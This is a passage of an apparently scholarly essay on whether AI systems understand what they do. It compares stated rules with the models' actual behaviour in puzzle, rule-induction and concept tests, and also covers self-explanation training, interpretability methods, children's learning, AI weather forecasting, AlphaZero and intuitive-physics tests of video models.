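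With pictures, by contrast, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They differ from the reciter, who memorised a formula she can't apply, because they had to find each rule from a few examples. They also often misread the pictures. Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as getting the size of the grid wrong or putting an object slightly out of place, in 49 per cent of o3's attempts and 77 per cent of Gemini's. A plumber who misreads a dirty gauge will predict the wrong level even if she understands the tank. For these puzzles, the stated rule was better evidence of what the model had grasped than its grid was.

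All this assumes that the stated rules were related to how the models found their answers. To check, the researchers compared each rule with the grid the model had produced, whether or not the grid was correct. The two agreed in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of input. So the models were not usually stating one rule and following another that gave a different grid, but they could still have made up rules to fit answers they had already reached. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's rule received the same grade all three times in only a little over half of the cases, so a single stated rule is weak evidence of how a model will tackle the same puzzle again.

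### Stated rules that do not match the predictions

Rules and predictions agreed much less often in an August 2026 study that used simpler data. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a list of 60 points on a plane, each belonging to one of several classes that formed patterns such as circles, spirals or a checkerboard. Without running code, the model had to classify a grid of 400 new points and explain the rule it had used. The researchers then drew the boundary that the stated rule implied and judged by eye whether it fitted the pattern.

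They did this for 20 datasets. In six, both the model's predictions and its stated rule fitted the pattern. In four, the predictions largely fitted but the rule, though it sounded plausible, did not. In the other ten, neither fitted. The model's explanation was therefore wrong for four of the ten datasets it predicted well. They report no dataset where the rule was right and the predictions were wrong. These proportions are rough, because there were only 20 datasets and no numerical standard for a good fit.

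The model may have had no correct rule to report. Garnelo and Czarnecki compared its predictions with those of 252 standard statistical methods, and the closest matches were methods that classify a new point from known points nearby. One of these, which copies the class of the nearest known point, agreed with the model on 91 per cent of the grid. A record-keeper could do the same by using the closest entry in her notebook whenever the exact one was missing. She would trace a spiral quite accurately without a formula for spirals, and if someone insisted on a rule, she would have to make one up. The agreement doesn't prove that the model works this way, but if it does, the four mismatches can be explained without a hidden rule. The sugar-factory controllers who relied on remembered cases were in a similar position.

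An earlier experiment with GPT-4 had the opposite result. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) used a task that psychologists had designed for people. The learner sees small sets of objects, such as "medium blue rectangle", and has to work out which of them an invented adjective like "wudsy" describes. After each set, the learner sees the right answers. For 34 of the 112 rules, the answer depends only on the object itself, as in "circle or blue". The other 78 require more complex logic and often involve comparisons with other objects in the set, as in "the same colour as another object". The researchers had GPT-4 state its current rule before it classified each new set.

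GPT-4's stated rules agreed with its own answers about 96 per cent of the time. On the 34 simpler rules, it classified 93 per cent of the later objects correctly, as well as people did, but only 44 per cent of its final rules were equivalent to the true one. For the 78 harder rules, none were. When the true rule was "the only blue circle in the set", GPT-4's final rule was "small blue circle", which gave the right answer for 98 per cent of the objects it had seen. The examples contained enough information to do better, since a program that searches through logical formulas found an equivalent of the true rule in 82 per cent of the simpler cases and 23 per cent of the harder ones.

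Loo and colleagues think the high agreement means that GPT-4's rules and answers came from a common source inside the model. But GPT-4 wrote down its rule first, so it could instead have classified the objects by following what it had just written. In that case the rule guided its answers, but may not have done so when GPT-4 worked without stating one. When the researchers didn't ask for a rule, its accuracy on the simpler rules rose from 93 to 99 per cent. GPT-4 seems to have picked up more about these rules than it could put into words. The psychologists who designed the task had noticed something similar in people, whose descriptions were generally much vaguer than the rules they seemed to be applying.

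### Correct definitions and faulty use

The reciter's kind of failure is easier to find when the rule appears many times in a model's training data. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then set three tasks for each concept a model had defined correctly: recognising examples, producing an example that met certain conditions, and editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

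When the models had to recognise examples, they were wrong about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. (The published figure is 0.55, on a scale where 1 stands for guessing.) When they had to produce or edit examples, they were wrong about 40 per cent of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it acknowledged that the word didn't fit the scheme.

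Mancoridis and colleagues use such cases to question whether exams written for people can test machines. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a subject, but it works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining haiku, writing one and judging other people's. A few well-chosen questions can therefore expose every misunderstanding people are likely to have. If a model can misunderstand haiku in ways no person would, it may answer those questions correctly and fail on others. The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

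The researchers' argument generously assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, but some pupils can recite a definition without being able to use the concept, like Dickens's Bitzer with his definition of a horse. The researchers partly accept this, and mention a student who can state the quadratic formula but may not understand it. They therefore ran a further analysis in which they credited a model with a concept only if it also recognised several examples correctly. Models that met this requirement were only slightly more likely to get ten more examples right. This strengthens the result for models, but no group of people took the same tests, and the researchers judged only informally that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes.

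To find out whether the models had consistent but mistaken ideas, the researchers asked each one to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini less than 2 per cent. Language models can therefore largely avoid contradicting themselves. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the study.

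The examiner's problem extends beyond those models, because how much a correct statement proves depends on how else the speaker could have come by it. A model that repeats a definition of slant rhyme has shown little more than the reciter has, since countless textbooks contain one. But if a model states the rule of a new grid puzzle, it must have worked the rule out from the examples, because the rule isn't written down anywhere.

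### Training a model to explain itself

Fine-tuning can make some of a model's explanations more faithful. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, such as "Hint: B". They recorded its answer to each question with and without the hint to see whether the hint changed it. They then trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and what the new answer would be.

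On new questions, the trained copy was completely right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for Qwen without this training. Without the training, Qwen reported that the hint would matter in fewer than one case in ten, although it mattered in about half. In this respect, it resembled the shoppers who denied that position had influenced them.

The researchers also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make the same predictions about Qwen, and it was right 58.1 per cent of the time. Llama has the same role here as the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson. If a model explained itself only from general knowledge about how models behave, another model with the same training should do equally well. Qwen's 25-point advantage suggests that the copy used something it shared with the original. Perhaps it ran the question through its own nearly identical machinery, like Heal's imagined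 woman with the spare heart.

The advantage doesn't depend on the explainer being the same model. In a separate task, the researchers trained several models to describe what various patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. The previous version, Llama-3-8B, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse on most measures. Explainers did better the more closely their internal activity resembled that of the model they were describing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is strictly self-explanation, because they trained the copy and left the original unchanged. The copy answers a fixed what-if question about what Qwen does with hints, and its answers have no bearing on whether Qwen understands the subjects of the questions.

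Comparison with an outsider is also useful when one model describes the inside of another. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined two methods that feed a model's internal activity into a second model, which then answers questions about it in English. For example, the first model reads a text about a country, and the second has to name the country's currency. A correct answer doesn't show that the first model's activity encoded the currency, because the second model could have answered from its own knowledge. When the researchers gave the second model only the original text, it did as well on average as the better method and much better than the other. In further tests, where the second model had knowledge that the first lacked, it often reported that knowledge as if it had found it in the first model.

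### Descriptions that identify without explaining

Anthropic introduced a more ambitious method of this kind in 2026, the *natural language autoencoder*. It uses two modified copies of the model. One copy takes the numbers that make up the model's internal state at a given point and describes them in a few English phrases. The other reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, and in published examples the method recovers about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the numbers. Since a vague or irrelevant description would make reconstruction difficult, a close reconstruction seems to show that the description is true.

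Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can help the second copy identify a state without explaining what the state does. In their example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the first part. Someone could then replace the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would fall only if the new wording made the reconstruction worse. Similarly, a plumber told to look at "the pipe behind the stairs" can find the pipe without knowing whether it carries water or gas.

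Anthropic's own tests are consistent with this. Deleting true claims about the input text from the descriptions harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But among the false claims, deleting those on a related topic did more harm than deleting those on an unrelated one, as one would expect if the score measures closeness and not truth. The results were noisy, and the researchers didn't test claims about the model's own reasoning. They also found that the descriptions included invented details at about the same rate throughout training.

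A better test, which Beckmann and colleagues used on the taxi network's map, is to change the model's internal state and see what the model does. In work before the autoencoder, Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity that seemed to stand for Texas and replaced it with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

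Descriptions from an autoencoder can lead to such tests. In one case, the description of a model's state after it wrote the first line of a rhyming couplet mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed the numbers from both versions, and used the difference between them to alter the model's state. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence about what the state does, but point out that the evidence comes from altering the model, not from the reconstruction score. Anthropic's researchers recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means.

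The critics' main worry is that no such check exists where people most want one. Suppose a state is described as the model's belief that someone is testing it. Researchers can confirm that the state changes when they make the test more realistic, but a state that responded only to artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way. This difficulty is real but perhaps smaller than the critics suggest, because they also propose a test that doesn't require knowing what the model really believes. Researchers would edit the part of a description that covers what a state does, alter the model to match, and watch its behaviour. This would leave open whether "belief" is the right word for the state, but it could still show what the model does differently because of it.

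### An honest explainer that makes things up

An agent can invent an explanation even if it is built to report exactly what it considers most likely. Parr and Pezzulo (2021), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, simulated such an agent in a T-shaped maze. The reward is in either the left or the right arm, and a cue in the third arm shows which. The agent starts in the centre, makes two moves, and is then asked to explain one of them.

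The agent has a model of the maze and a slower, higher-level model that tracks the agent's moves and what the agent knew at the time. In the ordinary version, the agent goes to the cue and then to the reward in the right arm. Asked about its first move, it answers that it did not know where the reward was, so it explored the cue. Asked about its second, it answers that by then it knew where the reward was and went to get it. Both answers are correct, and Parr and Pezzulo count them as a simple form of understanding.

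They then asked an agent that had never been through the maze to explain its moves. Its model assumed that it had made some, so it inferred which ones were most likely. Its first answer made little sense, because it claimed both that it had not known where the reward was and that it had gone straight to the reward on the left. But the agent also hears what it says and treats this as evidence about what happened. When asked again, it gave a consistent account in which it had guessed where the reward was and guessed wrong.

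The agent arrives at false answers by the same process as true ones, always giving the words that best fit its current beliefs, and nothing in it is designed to deceive. Parr and Pezzulo conclude that explaining one's own behaviour is always a matter of inference, which becomes confabulation when there is no evidence to constrain it. They compare their agent with people whose memory disorders lead them to describe events that never happened. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient who made the same kind of mistake after surgeons had separated the two halves of his brain. The half that controls speech had seen a chicken claw, and the other half a snowy scene. His left hand, guided by the half that had seen the snow, picked a picture of a shovel. When asked why, he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

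The simulation also shows why an explanation's consistency is poor evidence that it is faithful. The agent's second answer was more coherent than its first only because the agent had adjusted its beliefs to fit what it had already said. Parr and Pezzulo could tell that the explanation was false because they knew the agent had made no moves, just as the choice-blindness researchers knew which face each person had picked.

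The false story is still consistent with how the maze works. An agent that doesn't know where the reward is and goes straight to one of the arms without visiting the cue is guessing, and may well be wrong. The confabulating agent has used its model of the maze correctly to describe events that never happened. Its answer is useless as a report of what it did, but is still some evidence that it understands the maze.

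## What stating a generalisation adds

Suppose the operator manages to put his two-part model of the tank into words. If he understood the tank before, he may now understand it better, or he may only have shown other people what he already understood. Philosophers and psychologists have claimed that stating a rule has at least five benefits, and the tank can illustrate all of them.

### Five possible gains

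A stated rule is easy to apply in a new field. Some patients clear half of a drug from their bodies each day, just as the tank loses half its water. If such a patient takes 2 milligrams a day, the amount in her body after each dose will settle near 4 milligrams, for the same reason that the tank settles near 4 with one turn a day.

The operator can also combine the rule with other knowledge, such as algebra. The level stops changing when the nightly loss equals what the tap supplies:

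level ÷ 2 = 2 × turns, so level = 4 × turns

This is a new generalisation, and it gives the number of turns that will hold the tank at any level. With his internal model alone, he would have to picture many days in a row for each setting of the tap.

Writing the rule down may help him find his errors. Anyone who reads it can see that it does not mention the brim, so it will fail if the tap is open long enough. He can also teach the rule to his successor in a minute, whereas learning by practice might take weeks. And if the owner asks why the carpet is wet, he can give his reasons for what he did. Brandom would probably consider this the most important benefit, since he ties understanding to giving and asking for reasons.

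Explaining oneself to others is the only one of these benefits that clearly requires language, and even teaching can be done by example. An operator might notice, without putting it into words, that his medicine wears off in the same way that the tank empties. People may therefore get some of these benefits from a change in their thinking that happens before they can describe it.

### Children balancing blocks

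The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith thought that children go through such a change. In *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*, Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder (1974) asked 44 children aged four to nine to balance blocks across a narrow metal bar, and saw 23 again about a year later. Some blocks had evenly distributed weight and balanced in the middle. Others balanced off-centre because one end had an extra block glued to it or metal hidden inside it.

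Many of the four- to six-year-olds began by putting a block anywhere on the bar and letting go. When it fell, they tried again and pushed down hard above the point of contact. They gradually learned to feel which way a block was tipping, and could then balance even the weighted blocks. At about six, many children did worse. They placed every block at its midpoint, and when a weighted block fell, they tried the midpoint again more carefully or declared the block impossible to balance. Children of eight or nine took uneven weight into account and could balance both weighted and unweighted blocks.

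Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder call an idea like "things balance in the middle" a *theory-in-action*, because it shows in what children do even if they can't state it. Having a theory changes what counts as a mistake. A child who only wants the block to stay up treats an off-centre balance as a success, but a child with the midpoint theory can treat it as a counterexample. The theory made the six-year-olds worse at the task for a time, but it also gave them an idea they could correct.

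Karmiloff-Smith later developed these observations into a general theory, *representational redescription*. She proposed that a child first masters a task with a procedure that works as a whole but is cut off from the rest of what the child knows. Once the procedure works reliably, the child's mind recodes it in a simpler form, which loses some detail but can be compared and combined with other knowledge. At first the child is not conscious of this form. Further recoding makes it conscious and eventually lets the child put it into words. Success prompts the recoding more than failure does, and the old procedure remains available.

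If she is right, much of the benefit comes before people can put the generalisation into words. In another study, Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw a house or a man that doesn't exist. Children of about five changed the shape of some parts or left parts out, while those of eight to ten also borrowed parts from other things, such as wings for a house. The older children combined two kinds of knowledge without stating a rule for either. But other researchers later got much younger children to draw a man with two heads by showing them an example, so the five-year-olds may just not have thought of such changes.

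Putting an explanation into words may help children replace a mistaken theory. In 2000 Karen Pine and David Messer reported an experiment with children who could not yet balance uneven beams. Some watched an adult do it, while others watched and also explained what the adult was doing. The children who explained were more likely to improve than those who only watched.

### Explaining to oneself

People sometimes understand something better after explaining it, even without feedback or new information. *Learning By Thinking* (Lombrozo, 2017) describes a study of this effect in young children, using storybooks. Children often miss the general moral of a story and learn only something about its characters, for instance that these dogs should be nice to three-legged dogs. The researchers asked half of the children why certain events happened, and the other half yes-or-no questions about the same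 events. The children who had explained the events were much more likely to state a general moral, such as that people should be kind to those who are different. Stating the moral is a first step towards using it elsewhere, although a child can state a moral without following it.

In 2010 Joseph Jay Williams and Tania Lombrozo showed adults pictures of eight alien robots of two kinds. Body shape was easy to notice and correctly distinguished six of the eight robots, while the less obvious shape of the feet distinguished all eight. Participants who explained why each robot belonged to its kind discovered the rule about feet more often than those who described the robots, thought aloud or studied them freely. However, those who described the robots remembered more individual details.

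The participants who described the robots or thought aloud also used words, so speaking can't explain the difference. The benefit seems to have come from looking for a reason that covered every case. Talking aloud by itself also had no effect in the sugar factory experiments.

The same search can hinder learning when a pattern has exceptions. In 2013 Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder had people learn to classify vehicles in one experiment, and to predict how often various individuals gave to charity in another. In some versions, a broad pattern fitted most cases but was wrong about a few, so participants could get every answer right only if they also learned features of particular cases. Those who had to explain the cases learned less well than those who did not, because they kept looking for a pattern that would cover everything, much like the six-year-olds who kept placing weighted blocks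 at the midpoint.

Lombrozo once thought that explaining helps people revise their beliefs almost as probability theory recommends. She now doubts this, partly because in some experiments explaining moved people further from that ideal. Her own work suggests that people prefer explanations with few unexplained causes, even when the evidence favours another. She thinks explaining may partly serve to produce ideas that are easy to use and pass on but somewhat less accurate.

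### Rules simple enough to think with

Some scientists seem to face the same choice between ease of use and accuracy. *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta 2020) argues that the models that best predict the activity of brain cells give scientists less understanding of the brain than older, cruder models did.

One of her cases is software that controls a robotic arm or a cursor from recordings of the motor cortex, a brain area involved in movement. An early method assumes that each neuron fires most strongly for one preferred direction. It represents each neuron by an arrow in that direction, lengthens the arrow as the neuron fires more, and adds the arrows together. If one neuron prefers "down" and fires at a rate of 30, while another prefers "left" and fires at 10, the predicted movement is about 18 degrees left of straight down. A scientist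 can see without calculating that more firing from the second neuron would turn the movement further left. But the method also falsely assumes that neurons' preferred directions are spread evenly.

A newer method trains a neural network to match recordings with movements. In tests, it produced faster and more accurate movements than the best older method, but its builders can't say how a change in firing would alter the movement until they run the network. Chirimuuta finds the same trend in research on vision. Simple models that add up the light falling on different parts of a cell's field of view work for dots and bars but fail for photographs and films. Neural networks do much better. Researchers trained one only on random flicker, like television static, and it predicted fairly well how cells respond to natural scenes.

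Chirimuuta argues that even if researchers could write out a network's function as an equation, the equation would be less intelligible than the old models, because it would be nonlinear and have far more terms. Nobody could see from it what difference a change in one quantity would make. If so, stating a generalisation helps little unless the statement is simple enough to reason with.

Chirimuuta concludes that models can provide understanding even when they are false, but philosophers disagree about this. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) contrasts Catherine Elgin, who thinks simplified models can themselves provide understanding, with Insa Lawler, who thinks simplifications are only tools for reaching it. The arrow method fits either view. A scientist who knows its assumptions are false can still learn from it roughly how firing relates to movement.

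Crook and Kästner (2023), in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that understanding a model is different from using it to understand the brain. In their example, Bob predicts the behaviour of a system with five interacting factors by adding two numbers. He understands his model perfectly, but his predictions are poor. Alice has an accurate model with five terms. She leaves out one term and sometimes makes mistakes with the others, yet her predictions are better than Bob's. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the system better.

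The example isn't decisive, because it measures understanding by accuracy, and Chirimuuta denies that accuracy is enough. Alice can also do her sum in her head, which nobody could do with a large network. But Crook and Kästner give a stronger example from research on working memory. Leo Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks to remember items during a delay, and in some of them the connections could also change strength briefly. Both kinds coped with distractions, but the networks with changeable connections lost their abilities more gradually when the researchers removed connections, and their activity was more like that of a primate's prefrontal cortex. So the researchers learned from these networks that brief changes in connections make memory more robust, a generalisation they could state in a sentence even though nobody could write down the networks' full workings.

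Chirimuuta's trade-off may therefore hold for individual models but not for a whole science. Its extent also depends on the subject. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) suggests that there may be no simple model that adequately predicts behaviour as complex as recognising objects. If so, scientists who use a network are not giving up a simple and accurate model, because none exists.

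### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters rely on predictions from models whose rules nobody has stated. Traditional weather models use known laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move, while newer AI models learn from records of past weather. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. In that year's Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model was among the most accurate at predicting storm paths.

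This record is a good reason to trust the model, and stating a law would not make its past forecasts more accurate. But a law might help forecasters judge how far to trust the model in conditions absent from its training data. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues reported an experiment with an earlier AI weather model, FourCastNet. When they removed all the strongest tropical cyclones from its training data, it failed to forecast storms of that strength. But when they removed such storms from only one ocean region, it could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The model generalised across regions without anyone stating a rule, but not to storms stronger than those in its training data.

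Forecasters who use an AI model can still explain the weather. If the model predicts that a storm will turn north, a forecaster may see that a weakening ridge of high pressure will no longer hold the storm back. That explains the storm's path, even if the model arrived at its prediction in some other way. It also gives her a reason to doubt the forecast if the ridge does not weaken. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that a network can be useful when scientists can't explain its predictions, but denies that prediction is enough for deep understanding.

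### Learning chess from AlphaZero

People can also learn from a network through examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

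The researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activity along the lines of play it chose with its activity along lines it rejected. They looked for patterns, which they call concepts, that distinguished the two. They kept a concept only if positions illustrating it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero improve, a test that removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also discarded concepts that fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's.

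The grandmasters first chose a move in several positions for each concept. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. They chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before seeing its continuations, and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12. Of the 13 concepts, results improved for eight, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

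The experiment had only four players and no comparison group. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for moves that seem unnatural to people. Schut and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the improvement, since top players already look for such moves. They also found, in a test they did not run on people, that the weaker version of AlphaZero learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random positions, so the selected examples did contain something useful.

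The lessons contained few words, but they showed AlphaZero's continuations as well as the correct moves, and so answered some what-if questions. A preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues 2023), includes comments from the players, among them the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to the square where it was needed. AlphaZero first moved it to another square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back. After seeing this, the grandmaster explained that the advanced pawn would give White something to attack. The grandmaster had learned from an example and then put the reason into words, drawing on many chess ideas they already had.

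Schut and colleagues found it hard to label AlphaZero's concepts without oversimplifying them. They also suspect that familiar principles, such as bringing the king to safety early, keep people from considering some of its moves. This would be another case where stating a rule obscures its exceptions. But examples can also fail to teach a concept. One player found the right move in a position where White had fewer pieces but more space, then missed AlphaZero's move in a later position based on the same concept. Telling the player not to hurry to win back the lost material might have helped.

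### Skill and responsibility

A player who has learned to use such a concept has a skill, whether or not she can describe it. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, holds that skills of this kind are a form of understanding. On his account, an agent has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It has the skills to manipulate the system robustly and successfully to achieve its goals.
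- It is responsible for having gained those skills, so that it deserves praise for them.

Stuart distinguishes skills from mere abilities. Anyone with normal sight can see an X-ray, but a doctor has to learn to find a tumour in it, and she can control how she searches. She does not have to be able to state her method. Stuart cites a four-year study of ecologists by Luana Poliseli, which found that scientists often develop their skills before anyone spells out the corresponding methods. His account therefore does not support the view that understanding requires a stated rule.

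But it does exclude current AI. Stuart says responsibility requires awareness of the consequences of one's actions and control over them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is not aware of what a protein is, and he doubts that algorithms can act intentionally at all. He concludes that they have abilities but no skills. Because grasping an explanation or a structure often takes skill, he thinks AI will often lack the other kinds of understanding too. He does not argue at length that AI can't be responsible, and says he is following the majority view among philosophers of AI.

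The requirement that understanding deserve praise is the weakest part of the argument. Two plumbers could have the same knowledge and habits, one from years of practice and the other from an operation. Only the first deserves praise, but both look for leaks in the same places for the same reasons and can answer the same what-if questions, so it would be odd to say that only one understands leaks. Stuart allows for a "deviant" kind of understanding that deserves no praise, such as that of an adult who learns a new traffic sign without effort. Praise therefore seems to depend on how someone came to understand.

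Stuart also says that skills, unlike abilities, cannot be programmed. But AlphaZero acquired its chess concepts by playing; nobody programmed them. He could answer that real practice has to be intentional. His argument would then depend entirely on the claim that AI has no intentions. That claim is easier to accept for AlphaFold than for the robotic systems he mentions elsewhere, which design and carry out experiments with some independence.

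Stuart worries that without the requirement of responsibility, we would have to credit calculators and telescopes with understanding, since their abilities far exceed ours. The view that understanding is a working model also excludes the telescope, because a telescope has no model of the stars that it could alter to work out what would happen if one were heavier. Calculators are a harder case because they follow general procedures, but the natural question about them is also what they can work out, not whether they deserve praise.

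Responsibility matters more for the last of the five gains, answering for what one does. When a hurricane warning leads a city to evacuate, residents can reasonably expect someone to give reasons for the warning and to accept blame if those reasons were bad. A forecaster can do this even if she relied on a model that can't. That is a good reason to put the decision in the hands of a person who can explain it, however well the model understands storms.

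## Testing understanding in systems that can and cannot speak

A weather model can't explain why a storm turned north, so people can judge how well it understands storms only by what it does. Psychologists have the same difficulty with infants and animals. Over several decades they have learned that a subject can easily pass a wordless test for the wrong reason, and AI researchers who borrow their methods now face this problem too.

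### Infants and impossible events

Psychologists often find out what infants expect by timing how long they look at things. An experimenter shows an infant the same event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, then shows two new events, one possible and one impossible. If infants look longer at the impossible event, the experimenter infers that they expected something else. The beanbag experiments that Grimm cites used a version of this method.

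In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used looking time to test what infants of about five months expect of hidden objects. The infants first watched a screen swing like a drawbridge through a half-circle, from flat on one side to flat on the other. The experimenters then put a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it. In the impossible event, the screen swung all the way over, as if the box were no longer there. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, although they had grown bored with the full swing. The researchers concluded that infants of this age expect a hidden object to keep existing and to block the way.

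A simpler explanation is that infants like to watch things move, and the full swing contains more movement than the interrupted one. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues found that infants who hadn't first grown bored with the full swing looked at it longer than at the interrupted one, even when nothing stood in its way. Baillargeon and colleagues had run a control without an obstacle and found no such preference, so the dispute is partly about how repeated showings affect infants. A test can avoid this dispute by showing the same movement in two scenes, one where it is possible and one where it isn't.

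### Crows and the trap tube

Infants in these experiments only have to look, whereas an animal facing the trap-tube task has to act. Food lies in a transparent tube with a hole in its floor and a closed trap under the hole. The animal can eat the food if it moves it away from the hole, but loses it in the trap if it moves it over the hole.

In 2009 Alex Taylor and colleagues gave six New Caledonian crows two-hole versions of the task. Three of the crows learned to avoid the trap, and kept avoiding it after the experimenters removed visual features that the birds might have been using as signals. The same three then solved a similar problem on a table, even though the setup looked quite different from the tube. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the crows were reasoning about causes.

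The deflationary reading is that the crows had learned to move food away from holes. That rule also works on the table, because the trap there is a hole too. One of the experimenters' tests favours this reading. They put a trap on one side of the tube and, on the other, a hole that let the food drop out where the bird could get it. A crow that understood why a trap loses the food would choose the open hole, but the three crows did not avoid the trap. Moving food away from holes would not have helped them choose, because there was a hole on each side.

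Earlier experimenters had turned the tube upside down, so that the trap sat harmlessly above the food, and found that a capuchin monkey who had mastered the task still avoided the trap. But an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, and Francisco Silva and colleagues reported in 2005 that adult humans do it too. The tube with an open hole is a better test because a crow that follows the wrong rule there can lose its food.

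### Surprise in video models

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta adapted the looking-time method to V-JEPA, a network trained on videos. The network summarises each stretch of video as a list of numbers, and learns by predicting the summary of a missing stretch from the rest of the video, rather than predicting the picture itself.

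The researchers showed V-JEPA the start of a video and compared its predicted summary of the next frames with the summary of the actual frames. They called the difference *surprise*. They used pairs of videos that were identical except that one contained a physically impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The model passed if its surprise was greater for the impossible video.

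V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98 per cent of the pairs in the IntPhys dataset, 66 per cent in GRASP and 62 per cent in InfLevel, although it had not been trained to judge what is possible. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Untrained networks, a network that predicts pixels and two language models that can process video all scored much closer to chance. In a closer analysis, however, V-JEPA had no clear advantage over untrained networks on whether solid objects can pass through each other.

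A harder collection, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), shows the same movement both where it is possible and where it isn't. Each scene comes in four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either carries straight on or changes course. The ball can carry straight on only when there is no brick. A model whose prediction error is always higher for one of the two movements will be right about one pair of videos and wrong about the other. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5 per cent with its best settings, while people scored 96.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which watched the videos and answered in words, scored 55.6. Memory may explain some of these failures, because the cameras often move and objects stay out of sight for longer than in the older collections.

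Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested more directly whether V-JEPA 2 responds to physics or to movement. They simulated a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or an opening, and made it either stop at that height or keep falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the opening, yet the model's average surprise was greater for stopping in both cases. This suggests that the model was responding to the ball's movement rather than to whether the event was possible, much like an infant who looks longer because it likes the longer swing. They also set a single cut-off above which a video counted as impossible, and it wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the possible videos.

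They also found that a change of colour can raise the prediction error of models that plan actions. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), a model's prediction error rose when an object suddenly jumped to a random place. The jump breaks the laws of physics and a new colour need not, so a rise in error alone doesn't show which kind of change occurred.

A system can give the right answer in a test of surprise because of something other than the violation being tested. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible and measured the prediction error there alone. They tested a small network learning from footage recorded by head cameras on young children. Early in training, the network's total surprise gave the right answer for 66 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, the error at the violation favoured the wrong answer, but differences elsewhere outweighed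 it. In another 24 pairs, the error at the violation gave the right answer and the total gave the wrong one. Researchers who study infants have met the same problem, since where infants look can reveal a reaction that total looking time hides.

Video models may contain more knowledge of physics than their prediction errors reveal. Hristov and colleagues found that a linear probe of V-JEPA 2 correctly sorted possible from impossible videos on IntPhys 2 about 58 per cent of the time. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports 55 to 68 per cent for probes of a range of models, including some that generate video. Prediction errors are therefore a poor measure of this knowledge, but a better measure would not have found much more of it.

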